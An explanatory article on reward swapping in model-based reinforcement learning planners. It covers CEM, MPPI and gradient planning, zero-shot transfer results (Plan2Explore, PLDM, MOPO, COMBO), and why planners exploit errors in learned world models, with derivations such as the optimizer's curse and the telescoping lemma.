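# Reward swapping in model-based planners and the exploitation of world-model errors

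## What is reward swapping, and how does a planner with a learned model work?

Reward swapping means giving a planning system a new objective without changing its knowledge of the world. This is possible in systems that keep the two separate. The *world model* (or dynamics model) is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. The *planner* is a search procedure that tries out sequences of actions in the world model and returns the one with the best predicted score. The score comes from a *reward*, a function that rates states or actions. If a robot arm's model predicts well how cups slide, tip and lift, the same model should work both for lifting a cup and for pushing it across the table, with only the reward changed.

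Systems like this belong to model-based reinforcement learning. Model-free methods learn directly which actions lead to reward, without predicting what will happen, so they store what they learn about the environment in the same weights as the objective. Keeping the two separate is appealing for robots, which need many skills and for which data is expensive. However, Ke, Singh and colleagues (2019) warned in *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future* that a planner may return actions that do well in the model and poorly in the real environment.

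### Notation

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. The *true dynamics* T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that state s′ comes next. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each step. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The learned world model T̂ is an approximation of T fitted to recorded data.

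The *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The *value* J(π, T, R) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics T and reward R, and J(π, T̂, R) is the return the model predicts for the same policy. Many planning papers minimise a cost C instead. A cost, or a distance to a picture of the goal, is a reward with the sign reversed.

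*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has a pair of terms that suits this subject: an *environment* is a decision process with the reward left out, and a *task* is one with the dynamics left out. The value joins them in a simple way. Let F(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits state s and takes action a there. Then

J(π, T, R) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. The visit counts F depend on the policy and the dynamics, and the reward has no part in them. Put a new reward R′ into the sum and the old visit counts give the value of any policy under the new objective. With the true dynamics this involves no error at all. With a learned model the counts are wrong somewhere, and R′ may put its weight exactly there.

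Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses a behaviour because its world model wrongly predicts that the behaviour will score well. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines it as possible whenever there are two policies π and π′ with J(π, T̂, R) > J(π′, T̂, R) but J(π, T, R) < J(π′, T, R), meaning that π scores higher than π′ under the learned model T̂ but lower under the real dynamics T.

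### One planning cycle

Modern planners mostly work from camera images, and they plan in a *latent* space, where a short list of numbers stands in for each image. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, set out the usual arrangement. With a sampling planner, one cycle runs like this:

1. **Encode.** An encoder network turns the current image into a latent state z₁ and the goal image into a latent state z_goal.
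2. **Sample.** The planner draws N candidate sequences, each H actions long. H is the planning horizon.
3. **Roll out.** For each candidate, the world model predicts the state after the first action, takes that prediction as input together with the second action, and so on to the end of the sequence.
4. **Score.** The reward rates the predicted result. With a goal image, the cost is commonly the squared distance between the last predicted state and z_goal.
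5. **Refit.** The planner shifts its sampling distribution toward the candidates with the best scores, then samples again.
6. **Execute.** After a fixed number of rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the chosen plan, or the first few.
7. **Replan.** The camera takes a new image and the cycle starts over.

The planner uses the reward only in the scoring step, which is why swapping it is expected to be easy. The last two steps make up *replanning*, or model predictive control. Prediction errors accumulate along a rollout because each prediction becomes the input of the next. A new observation removes the accumulated error but doesn't prevent errors within the next plan.

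The most common sampling planner is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) describes the following version. The planner keeps a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of every action in the sequence. It draws candidates as μ + σ·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and clips them to the range of allowed actions. It then ranks them by predicted cost and keeps the best K, called the *elite set*. The mean and standard deviation of the elites become μ and σ for the next round, with a lower limit on σ so that the search does not collapse too early. After the last round, the planner returns the sequence with the lowest predicted cost it has seen, though some implementations return the final mean instead.

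The planner in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) imagines 9,000 futures to make a single plan. It draws 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds and keeps 30 elites. Its horizon is five actions, and the environment repeats each action for five steps, so the plan looks 25 steps ahead. Latent planning is attractive largely because it is fast. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a study of video models that includes a planner for a robot arm, CEM needed 16 seconds per action with 800 candidates, ten rounds and a horizon of one. The comparison system, which generates video, needed four minutes with 80 candidates.

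Cai and colleagues point out that CEM uses the model's scores both to select the final sequence and, at every refit, to determine where to search next. One sequence with a falsely low cost can bring its neighbours into the elite set and shift the distribution towards them, and good sequences may then never be scored.

The researchers tested this on two simulated walking and running tasks, running CEM for four rounds from saved states with 256 candidates and 32 elites. In one of two branches, they replaced the first elite set with the 32 sequences that did best when executed in the simulator. Both branches then used the same imperfect model. In all 12 combinations of task and training seed, the branch with the corrected first round ended with a plan that scored better in the simulator. The test needs a simulator that can execute every candidate, so it can diagnose the problem but not fix it.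 It distinguishes *ranking errors*, where the model gives better scores to sequences that do worse in the environment, from *search errors*, where the planner misses sequences that the model would have scored better than those it found. Without access to the environment, a planner can reduce only its search errors.

### Other ways to search

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) keeps the loop and changes the refit. In CEM the elites all count equally and the other candidates count for nothing. MPPI gives each candidate k a weight proportional to

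exp(−(Cₖ − C_min)/τ),

where Cₖ is its predicted cost and C_min the lowest cost in the batch. The weighted average of the candidates becomes the new mean. The temperature τ sets how steeply the weights fall off: at a very low temperature the average nearly copies the best candidate, and at a high one it blends them all. Hybrids exist too. The planner in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) first picks an elite set and then applies the exponential weights inside it.

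Gradient-based planning drops the sampling. A neural world model is differentiable, so a computer can work out how the predicted cost would change with a small change to each action. The planner starts from some action sequence **a** and repeats the update

**a** ← **a** − η∇C(**a**),

with η as the step size and the model's weights frozen. Each step improves one sequence directly, without the thousands of rollouts that CEM needs.

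Which search works best depends on the task. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared CEM, two gradient planners and an off-the-shelf optimiser in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* CEM with squared distance did best overall. Gradient planning with the Adam optimiser did best on a set of simulated arm tasks where moving straight toward the goal is enough. But gradient planners did very poorly in mazes and around walls, where the search got stuck in local minima.

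The choice of search method also affects how exposed a planner is to model error. In a simulated maze, Agrawal and colleagues compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance that the same actions reached in the simulator. Under gradient planning, the predicted distance shrank but the simulator distance did not, while under CEM the two stayed close. This suggests that how exploitable a model is depends partly on the planner, although one maze is weak evidence for ranking planners in general.

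### Where the expectation of easy swapping comes from

The idea took hold in robotics with *visual foresight*, a method from the late 2010s. A robot pushes and picks up objects on its own for long periods, with no reward, and a network learns from the recordings to predict video from actions. A person then supplies a goal, for instance as an image, and the robot searches for actions that lead there. One model handled many tasks, from putting an apple on a plate to folding shorts. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) explain the intuition that knowledge of physics carries over between tasks and is "largely decoupled from goal-centric knowledge". They also report that planners exploited inaccuracies in the model and the reward, which made performance inconsistent.

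The idea appeared much earlier in psychology. In the latent learning experiments associated with Edward Tolman, rats explored a maze that held no food. When food later appeared in the goal box, they soon ran to it about as directly as rats that had found food there all along. They had learned the layout without any reward and could use it once there was food to reach.

Devaluation experiments lower the value of a reward instead of adding one. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less appealing, for example by pairing it with illness. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If it presses less from the start, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with the food's new value, whereas if it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit.

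In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) treat both results as hallmarks of model-based planning, and they built a task to test for the same thing in people. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the design in detail. A participant chooses between two options. Each leads to its own second stage 70 per cent of the time and to the other option's second stage otherwise. There the participant chooses again and may win money, with odds that drift slowly through the experiment.

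Model-free and model-based learners respond differently when a rare transition leads to a payout. A model-free learner repeats its first choice because it was followed by a payout. A learner with a model of the transitions tends to switch, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the place that paid. Daw and colleagues found both tendencies in people's choices, and also in a signal in the ventral striatum that they had expected to be purely model-free. The task is of little use for judging whether planning is worth the effort, because in the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, model-based planning earned no more on it than model-free learning did.

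Adjusting at once to a changed reward thus became the accepted sign that an animal or a person uses a model. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) applied this test to deep learning agents in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent that passes the test probably has a model, but an agent with a model can still fail, depending on what else its training has tied to the old reward.

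### Three designs, three kinds of swap

Swapping is simplest when the planner receives its reward at test time. The robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* uses a model that learned from under 62 hours of robot-arm video, with no reward, task labels or record of which attempts succeeded. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner tries to minimize the distance to it in latent space. To have the robot pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the researchers supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The planner worked toward the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. The reward therefore changed twice within one trial, while the model's weights stayed the same. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, use the same scheme with models of up to 8 billion parameters and a single picture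 of the final state.

The reward can be a picture or any formula that a programmer writes. But a latent state has no labelled entry for height or speed, so those quantities must be estimated from it before a formula can use them. Cai and colleagues fitted a linear readout to do this, then scored plans by how closely the simulated body kept to a target height, orientation and velocity. The swap then depends on the readout as well as the world model.

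A second design learns the reward too. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train an encoder and a dynamics model together with a network R̂ that predicts the reward and a network Q that predicts the return from a given state onward. The planner, a form of MPPI, looks for actions that maximise

R̂(z₀, a₀) + γR̂(z₁, a₁) + … + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H).

The Q term makes short plans workable by estimating the return beyond the horizon. It also makes reward swapping much harder, because Q still predicts returns under the old reward after R̂ is replaced. Cai and colleagues ran such agents with a horizon of three and γ = 0.99. If rewards arrived at an even rate, the three planned steps would account for about 3 per cent of the discounted total, so a planner with a new R̂ and an old Q would still mostly optimise the old objective. The old reward also affects the search, because some candidate sequences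 come from a policy trained to maximise Q.

The third design trains a policy in advance and does not search when it acts. DreamerV3, a well-known example, trains its policy on rollouts generated by its world model, and the finished policy maps states directly to actions. A new reward has no effect on the policy until someone retrains it. Retraining can take place inside the model, by generating rollouts, scoring them with the new reward and updating the policy. In principle, the robot does not need to move during retraining, as long as the predicted states contain what the new reward measures. Swapping the reward therefore requires a training run, whereas the goal-image planner needs only a new picture. The retrained policy can also exploit errors in T̂, just as a planner can.

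## Does a planner follow a reward its model was never trained with?

A planner usually follows a reward its model was never trained with, provided the training data contain the kinds of movement the new goal needs. The evidence comes from simulated robots and mazes, where researchers gathered data without the new goal in mind and then chose the reward. Agents given a new reward this way mostly scored below agents trained for that goal from the start, and they failed completely at some goals.

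### Exploration first, reward later

In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) built Plan2Explore, an agent that learns about its environment before it has a task. Alongside the world model, it trains five small networks that each predict the features of the next camera image. Their predictions are similar where the agent has plenty of data and differ where it has little, so their variance serves as the reward during exploration. The agent learns inside its world model how to reach places where the variance will be high, then goes there, records what happens and retrains the model. Prediction error would be a worse signal because it never falls in parts of the environment that are random, whereas the five predictions converge to the same average there and their variance disappears.

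After exploration, the researchers supply the reward function for a task. They use it to label the recorded data, train a reward predictor on the labels, and train a policy inside the world model. In the *zero-shot* test, they score the policy without first training it in the environment.

The experiment used 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies, with only images as input. The comparison agent, Dreamer (the predecessor of DreamerV3), received the task reward throughout. Both agents had 3.5 million steps of experience. Another agent trained its model on data from random actions.

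| Task | Plan2Explore | Random-action data | Dreamer, with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper hop | 433 | 12 | 337 |
| Cheetah run | 784 | 1 | 889 |
| Walker walk | 911 | 766 | 966 |
| Finger turn hard | 271 | 464 | 436 |
| Quadruped walk | 183 | 130 | 921 |
| Reacher hard | 67 | 4 | 438 |
| Average of all 20 | 564 | 342 | 695 |

Sekar and colleagues write that their agent almost matches Dreamer. It averaged 81 per cent of Dreamer's score, a strong result for a model trained without any task, but it failed badly on some tasks. The four-legged robot, for example, barely walked. On four of the 20 tasks, the agent scored higher on the new reward when its model was trained on data from random actions than on data from deliberate exploration.

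A little training with the task reward narrowed the gap. After one million steps of exploration and 150,000 steps with the task reward, Plan2Explore averaged 644 across eight tasks, compared with 700 for a Dreamer agent that had trained on the task for all 1.15 million steps.

Sekar and colleagues also tested reward swapping on the cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They compared the Plan2Explore model with one that Dreamer had trained while learning to run forward, using three new rewards: for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Dreamer's model was good enough for running forward, but on the new tasks it did about as badly as a model trained on random exploration. It failed even at running backward. Plan2Explore did better on all three. Dreamer's model had learned from narrow data and also from the running reward, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two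 caused the poor results.

### Attaching a new reward to a latent state

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, propose a design that supplies the labelled entries a latent state lacks, and so removes Plan2Explore's labelling step. Their model is a version of DreamerV3 with an extra network that estimates a short list of named properties s, such as the agent's coordinates, from the latent state z. The reward depends on those properties alone:

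P(r | z) = Σ P(r | s) · P(s | z),

summed over the possible values of s. On a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal square, this reduces to the probability that x is the goal's column times the probability that y is its row. To move the goal, a user changes two numbers. A search procedure can then plan for the new goal at once, or a policy can train for it inside the model.

However, the new reward can only use properties on the list, and the estimates of those properties have to be right. Tamassia and colleagues warn that when the training labels cover only part of the environment, the network may assign labelled coordinates to unlabelled places. A swapped reward would then be given in the wrong place, even if the dynamics model predicted the movement correctly.

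### Turning a goal into something to avoid

Planning toward a goal image also avoids the labelling step, and *LaLa-World* (2026) describes it as the pattern in more recent work. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared it with the alternatives in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. Their planner, PLDM, learns its model from recorded movements without rewards. It searches with MPPI, sums the distance to the goal over all the predicted states and replans after every step.

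They compared it with five methods that learn a policy from the same recordings and don't plan. Four of these are *goal-conditioned*, meaning the policy takes a goal as an extra input and learns to reach it. The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states. It also learns a policy that can move in any direction through that space.

The main environment is a 64-by-64-pixel picture of two rooms with a door between them. A dot has to reach a random point in the other room within 200 steps. With three million recorded steps of good data, planning with PLDM came last, succeeding in 79.6 per cent of trials. The goal-conditioned methods succeeded in 86 to 96 per cent, and HILP succeeded in all of them.

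The ranking of the methods changed with worse data. When the recorded dot moved at random and mostly stayed near its starting point, PLDM and HILP held up best. The goal-conditioned methods learn from pairs of states within one recording, so their training included few distant goals. With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM still succeeded almost half the time, more than any other method.

Sobal and colleagues then reversed the goal. A second dot chased the first along the shortest path, and the first had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. For PLDM, the researchers changed only the sign of the cost, so that the planner maximised the latent distance to the chaser, and did not train the model further. They could not test the goal-conditioned methods, because those policies can only approach a state, but they could test HILP by reversing its direction of movement.

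PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a larger distance. HILP had been perfect at reaching goals and PLDM the weakest of the six, so skill at reaching goals did not predict skill at fleeing them. This is a clear example of reward swapping, but an easy one, because the training data covered both rooms well, the dynamics were deterministic, and fleeing uses the same movements as approaching. The flexibility also required more computing time, with planning taking 13.4 seconds per episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for a trained goal-conditioned policy.

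### Data from running, a reward for jumping

The new goal is harder when the recorded behaviour served a different one. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, built two tests of this kind. They trained a cheetah and a four-legged "ant" to run forward as fast as possible, and kept everything the two had done during a million steps of training. Then they replaced the rewards in the recordings. The cheetah's new reward added 15 times its height above the starting position, which favours jumping while running. The ant's rewarded speed at an angle of 30 degrees:

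r = vₓ cos 30° + v_y sin 30° − control cost.

The agent had to learn the new behaviour from the recordings alone. MOPO's model predicts the reward together with the next state, so it was trained on the new labels. The experiment therefore tests whether data collected for one goal can be used to learn another.

MOPO trains a policy on short rollouts in the model, with a penalty for entering regions where the model is unreliable. The argument for the penalty runs as follows:

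1. **Trace the gap.** By a lemma, the difference between a policy's predicted return and its real return is a sum of one-step errors over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model.
2. **Bound each error.** Suppose that u(s, a) is at least as large as the distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one. The resulting error in value is then at most c·u(s, a). With rewards between 0 and 1, c can be 1/(1−γ), the highest return possible.
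3. **Subtract the bound.** Set λ = γc and replace the reward with r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).
4. **Optimise the new reward.** Every policy's predicted return under r̃ is now no higher than its real return under r. A policy with a high penalised score must do at least that well in reality.

With γ = 0.99, λ is 99. If the model puts 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next state, the reward for that step falls by 0.99, which is almost the maximum a step can give.

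The resulting policy π̂ satisfies, for every other policy π,

J(π̂, T, R) ≥ J(π, T, R) − 2λε(π),

where ε(π) is the discounted total of u along π's rollouts in the model. A policy that stays near the recorded data has a small ε, so MOPO should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better. But the policy that best serves a new goal may pass through badly covered states, and then ε is large and the bound is nearly empty.

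Nobody can compute a valid u without knowing the true dynamics. In practice, Yu and colleagues train seven networks and keep the best five. Each predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and u is the largest of the five spreads. They set λ by hand, to 1 for the cheetah and 2 for the ant, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

| Method | Cheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
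| Average recorded episode | −1,023 | 867 |
| Best recorded episode | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| MOPO | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| MOPO without the penalty | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| MBPO (model-based, no penalty) | 2,971 ± 1,262 | 14 ± 66 |
| SAC (model-free) | −3,588 ± 1,436 | −966 ± 778 |
| BEAR (model-free) | 17 ± 60 | 1,658 ± 16 |
| BRAC-p (model-free) | 1,070 ± 232 | 1,807 ± 265 |
| BRAC-v (model-free) | 871 ± 41 | 2,333 ± 139 |

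MOPO builds on MBPO. BEAR and BRAC keep their policies close to the recorded behaviour, which limits them when the recordings show the wrong behaviour. On the jumping task, MOPO scored more than twice as high as the best recorded episode, and no model-free method scored close to that. But on the ant task, MOPO beat BRAC-v by less than 10 per cent.

Without the penalty, the ant's score fell to almost nothing. The cheetah's score varied so much between runs that its average means little, and MBPO, which also has no penalty, did fairly well on the same task. The penalty made a very large difference on the new goals but almost none on a cheetah task that kept its original reward, where MOPO scored 6,406 with it and 6,409 without it.

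### Later results on the relabelled tasks

*COMBO* (2021) reports higher scores on both tasks, 5,309 for jumping and 2,777 for the ant, with a method that lowers the estimated value of model-generated behaviour and does not need u. It also finds that u predicts the model's real errors on these tasks poorly. Yu and colleagues, however, concluded that u was a good estimate because replacing it with the true error on the jumping task gave a slightly lower score, 3,819. It seems more likely that the jumping task requires some penalty, but that a crude one is enough.

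The penalty can also keep a policy from learning the new goal. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a harder jumping task, with recordings from a random policy and an extra deduction when the cheetah is in an unhealthy state. MOPO scored −1,882, and the researchers judged its policy too conservative to run at all. Their own method, ORPO, scored 4,868, so the recordings held enough information to learn the task. ORPO trains one policy with a *bonus* for uncertainty, r + λu, to generate rollouts in unfamiliar regions, and then trains the final policy on those rollouts with the usual penalty.

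### Goals inside and outside the coverage

Swapping worked most reliably when the data already contained the movements the new goal required. This was true of the chase in the two rooms and of a door-closing task in *COMBO*. The data for the door task came from a robot arm that had learned to open the door, but 5 per cent of the recorded episodes still counted as successes under the new reward. *COMBO* reports 98 per cent success for its own method and 66 per cent for MOPO.

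Yu and colleagues looked for the point where this stops by turning the ant's goal further from the direction of its recorded runs.

| Direction | Best recorded episode | Average recorded episode | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2,312 | 867 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 3,169 | 1,106 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 1,954 | 847 | 841 |
| 90° | 839 | −902 | −503 |

At 45 degrees, MOPO scored below the best recorded episode. At 60 degrees it did no better than the average recorded episode, and at 90 degrees its score was negative. The ant's body and the ground were the same at every angle.

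A planner can fail when its training data cover the right places but lack the transitions between them. Sobal and colleagues removed every recording in which the dot passed through the door, leaving plenty of data from both rooms. PLDM's success rate fell from 79.6 to 34.4 per cent, and the goal-conditioned methods dropped to between 8 and 26 per cent. HILP still succeeded every time, so PLDM's failure depended on how it learns and plans as well as on the missing transitions.

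New surroundings gave the opposite result. Sobal and colleagues trained all six methods on random movements in as few as five small mazes and tested them in mazes with different walls. Only PLDM reliably reached its goals, although every method had succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time in a single fixed maze. The new mazes still consisted of familiar corridors and corners. PLDM's predictor here was a convolutional network, which probably helped because it applies the same local rule everywhere in the picture.

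Whether a dataset covers enough depends on the agent that will use the model. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV3 agents on 31 tasks in the normal way, then trained new agents on the complete recordings of the first ones, with the same reward. Only the random starting weights and the order of the data differed, yet the new agents often did worse. In a simple maze, the original agent reached the goal by a route whose squares appeared a median of 650 times in the recordings. The new agent took a route whose squares appeared about 55 times, and failed. Its policy had exploited errors in the model during training, and it collected no new experience to correct them. Adding exploration data reduced the problem, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough. Changing the reward can lead an agent out of the well-covered region much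 more easily than changing the starting weights and data order.

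## Why does planning seek out the errors of a learned model?

A plan can get a high predicted score because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases. Searching for high-scoring plans therefore also favours plans that benefit from the model's errors. The harm depends on how many plans the planner compares, how far they lead from the training data, and which reward it uses, so changing the reward can make a harmless error serious.

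### The best of many predictions

Errors can mislead a planner even if the model is right on average. Suppose that the model's prediction for plan i is

V̂ᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ,

where vᵢ is the plan's true value and the error eᵢ averages zero. Let w be the plan with the highest prediction and b the plan that is truly best. The prediction for w is at least as high as the one for b, and the true value of w is at most as high as that of b. Therefore

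V̂_w − v_w ≥ V̂_b − v_b = e_b.

The right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's prediction is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. People who pick the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased.

If every plan is truly worth 0 and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the best of 10 plans looks worth about 1.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 9,000 only about 3.8. In a real planner, similar plans share much of their error, so 9,000 candidates are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

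The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), the expected overestimate for three options with equal true values is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are spaced three standard deviations apart. A planner often compares many plans of nearly equal value, which makes its predictions too high, although it loses little value by choosing the wrong one among them.

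Now suppose that the true values also vary, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the errors have variance σ². If both are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives

expected true value of the winner = V̂_w / (1 + σ²).

With σ² = 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has a predicted value of about 4.6, twice its true value of about 2.3. Searching more plans still helps, since the highest-scoring of 10 has a true value of only about 1.1. The optimizer's curse alone therefore explains why plans fall short of their predictions, but not why a planner would do worse by searching harder.

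Planning favors the plans that the model predicts worst only if the errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose that all 1,000 plans are worth 0, and that the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 900 plans near the training data and 1 for the other 100. The model's highest estimate will be about 0.3 among the 900 and about 2.5 among the 100, so the planner will almost always pick one of the 100 plans that the model predicts worst. Bayes' rule could correct this by shrinking each prediction according to its error variance, but nobody knows that variance for plans that lead far from the data.

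Rare, large errors are even worse. Suppose the true values of plans follow a standard normal distribution and the model predicts them exactly, except that for one plan in 1,000 it predicts 100 when the true value is 0.

| Plans compared | Chance of including a falsely rated plan | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

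More search improves the result at first and then makes it much worse, while the predicted value only goes up. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) describes a similar case in practice, found by Boney and colleagues, in which the true return fell over successive planning iterations while the predicted return stayed high.

### Errors along a rollout

The errors are uneven largely because of what the training data covers. The data contains only the states and actions that the behaviour policy produced, but the search can include others in a plan. Ke and colleagues point out that a planner that optimises actions directly can produce sequences unlike any in the training data. They also consider one-step prediction error, the usual measure of a model's accuracy, a poor guide to how well planning will work, because it leaves out what happens when the model runs on its own predictions.

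A short derivation shows how errors build up. Let f be the true dynamics and f̂ the model, both deterministic. Let d_h be the distance after h steps between the predicted state ŝ_h and the state s_h that the same actions really produce. After one more action a,

d_{h+1} ≤ ‖f̂(ŝ_h, a) − f(ŝ_h, a)‖ + ‖f(ŝ_h, a) − f(s_h, a)‖ ≤ ε + L·d_h.

The first term is the new error, which is at most ε. The second is the old error carried forward. L, the *Lipschitz constant*, is the largest factor by which one step of the true dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. Starting from d₀ = 0, the error after H steps is at most

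ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same rate of growth. If L is 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10ε. If L is 1.1, it can reach about 6ε after five steps and more than 1,100ε after 50. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel.

However, the bound assumes that ε holds everywhere. The new error at each step arises at ŝ_h, a state that the model predicted and that may be unlike anything in the training data. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) explain how this happens in simulated robots in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*. For example, a model may store the angle of a pole as a sine and a cosine, and the valid pairs of numbers form a circle. A small error moves the prediction off the circle, to a point that corresponds to no possible angle. The model has no training data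 there, so its predictions are essentially random, and a search can exploit them to get a high predicted reward.

Lutter and colleagues found that adding noise to the model's inputs during training can help, because the model then learns to return to valid states. Without this noise, one type of model failed on ball in cup, a task in which the robot swings a ball on a string into a cup.

The same task shows that a model with a lower average error can be worse for planning. The planner did well only with a model that predicted in coarse steps of about 1/25 of a second. With steps of 1/50 of a second, the model's mean squared error was about ten times smaller, but the planner did badly. Lutter and colleagues suggest that the model does not have to predict the ball's path after a collision precisely, as long as it never predicts that the ball passes through the cup. A different reward, such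 as one for the ball's height after a bounce, might require the model to predict that path precisely.

### Which errors matter depends on the reward

The *telescoping lemma*, which Yu and colleagues use to justify MOPO's penalty, expresses this exactly. Take a policy π and a reward R. Let V(s) be the true value of state s, meaning the expected return from s onward under π and the real dynamics T. For each state and action, define

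D(s, a) = E[V(s′)] with s′ from T̂ − E[V(s′)] with s′ from T.

D is the amount by which the model overrates the next state, measured in true value. The lemma states that

J(π, T̂, R) − J(π, T, R) = γ Σ F̂(s, a) · D(s, a),

where F̂(s, a) is the discounted visit count in the model's rollouts. The proof replaces the real dynamics with the model one step at a time:

1. **Mix the two.** Let W_j be the expected return if the first j transitions follow the model and all later ones follow the real dynamics. W₀ is then the true return J(π, T, R). As j grows, W_j approaches the predicted return J(π, T̂, R).
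2. **Split the gap.** The difference between the predicted and the true return is (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + …, because the terms in between cancel.
3. **Compare neighbours.** W_j and W_{j+1} share their first j transitions, so they have the same expected rewards up to step j. They differ in the next transition, which is real in W_j and predicted in W_{j+1}. After it, both follow the real dynamics, so the rest is worth V(s_{j+1}), discounted by γ^(j+1). This gives W_{j+1} − W_j = γ^(j+1) E[D(s_j, a_j)].
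4. **Add up.** The states and actions before the switch all come from the model. Adding γ^j E[D(s_j, a_j)] over all steps therefore weights each pair by F̂(s, a), and one factor of γ remains in front.

An error affects the predicted return only if the policy reaches it in the model and the predicted next state has a different value from the real one. Confusing two rooms, for example, doesn't affect the predicted return if both rooms have the same value. Because V depends on the reward, replacing R changes D for the same state and action, even though the model and environment stay the same. It also changes which policy looks best, and therefore which errors occur in the rollouts.

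The lemma also shows why planning favours errors that inflate the predicted return. The predicted return is the true return plus γ Σ F̂·D, and the planner maximises the total. It can increase this total by choosing a better policy or one that passes through errors where D is positive. Errors with a negative D make a policy look worse than it is, so the planner tends to avoid them.

How much a prediction error matters depends on the reward. If V changes by at most K per unit of distance between states, and the dynamics are deterministic, then D is at most K times the distance between the predicted and the real next state. When V rises gradually toward the goal, a small prediction error therefore produces only a small D. But if the reward is available only in a narrow region, V can be very steep at the edge, and the same error can produce a large D. Yu and colleagues note that it is generally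 impossible to check how steep V is, since nobody knows the true values.

### A corridor with one wrong transition

Suppose a robot starts in a corridor. Moving left takes it to room A, and moving right takes it into a wall, so it stays where it is. The learned model predicts the move to A correctly but wrongly predicts that moving right leads to a room B. Once in A or B, the robot stays there and earns that room's reward at every step. It earns nothing in the corridor. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, or 9 if it begins one step later.

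| Reward | Policy | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in A, 0 in B | Always left | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in A, 0 in B | Always right | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 in A, 1 in B | Always left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 in A, 1 in B | Always right | 9 | 0 |

With the reward in A, the error is harmless. The planner goes left, and the model still predicts the correct return for a robot that always goes right, because standing in B or at the wall gives zero reward.

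With the larger reward in B, the planner goes right. Under the policy "always right", B has value 10 and the start has value 0, so D is 10 for that move. The model visits the start once before it predicts arrival in B, so the lemma gives a gap of 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9, as in the table. The robot earns nothing but could have earned 0.9 by going left. These two policies meet the formal definition of exploitation, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such pairs are essentially unavoidable in large sets of policies.

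Replanning does not help here. After the failed move, the robot observes that it is still at the start, and the planner returns the same plan because the model has not changed. The robot pushes against the wall forever. Retraining the model on the failed move would correct the error, but the model is frozen.

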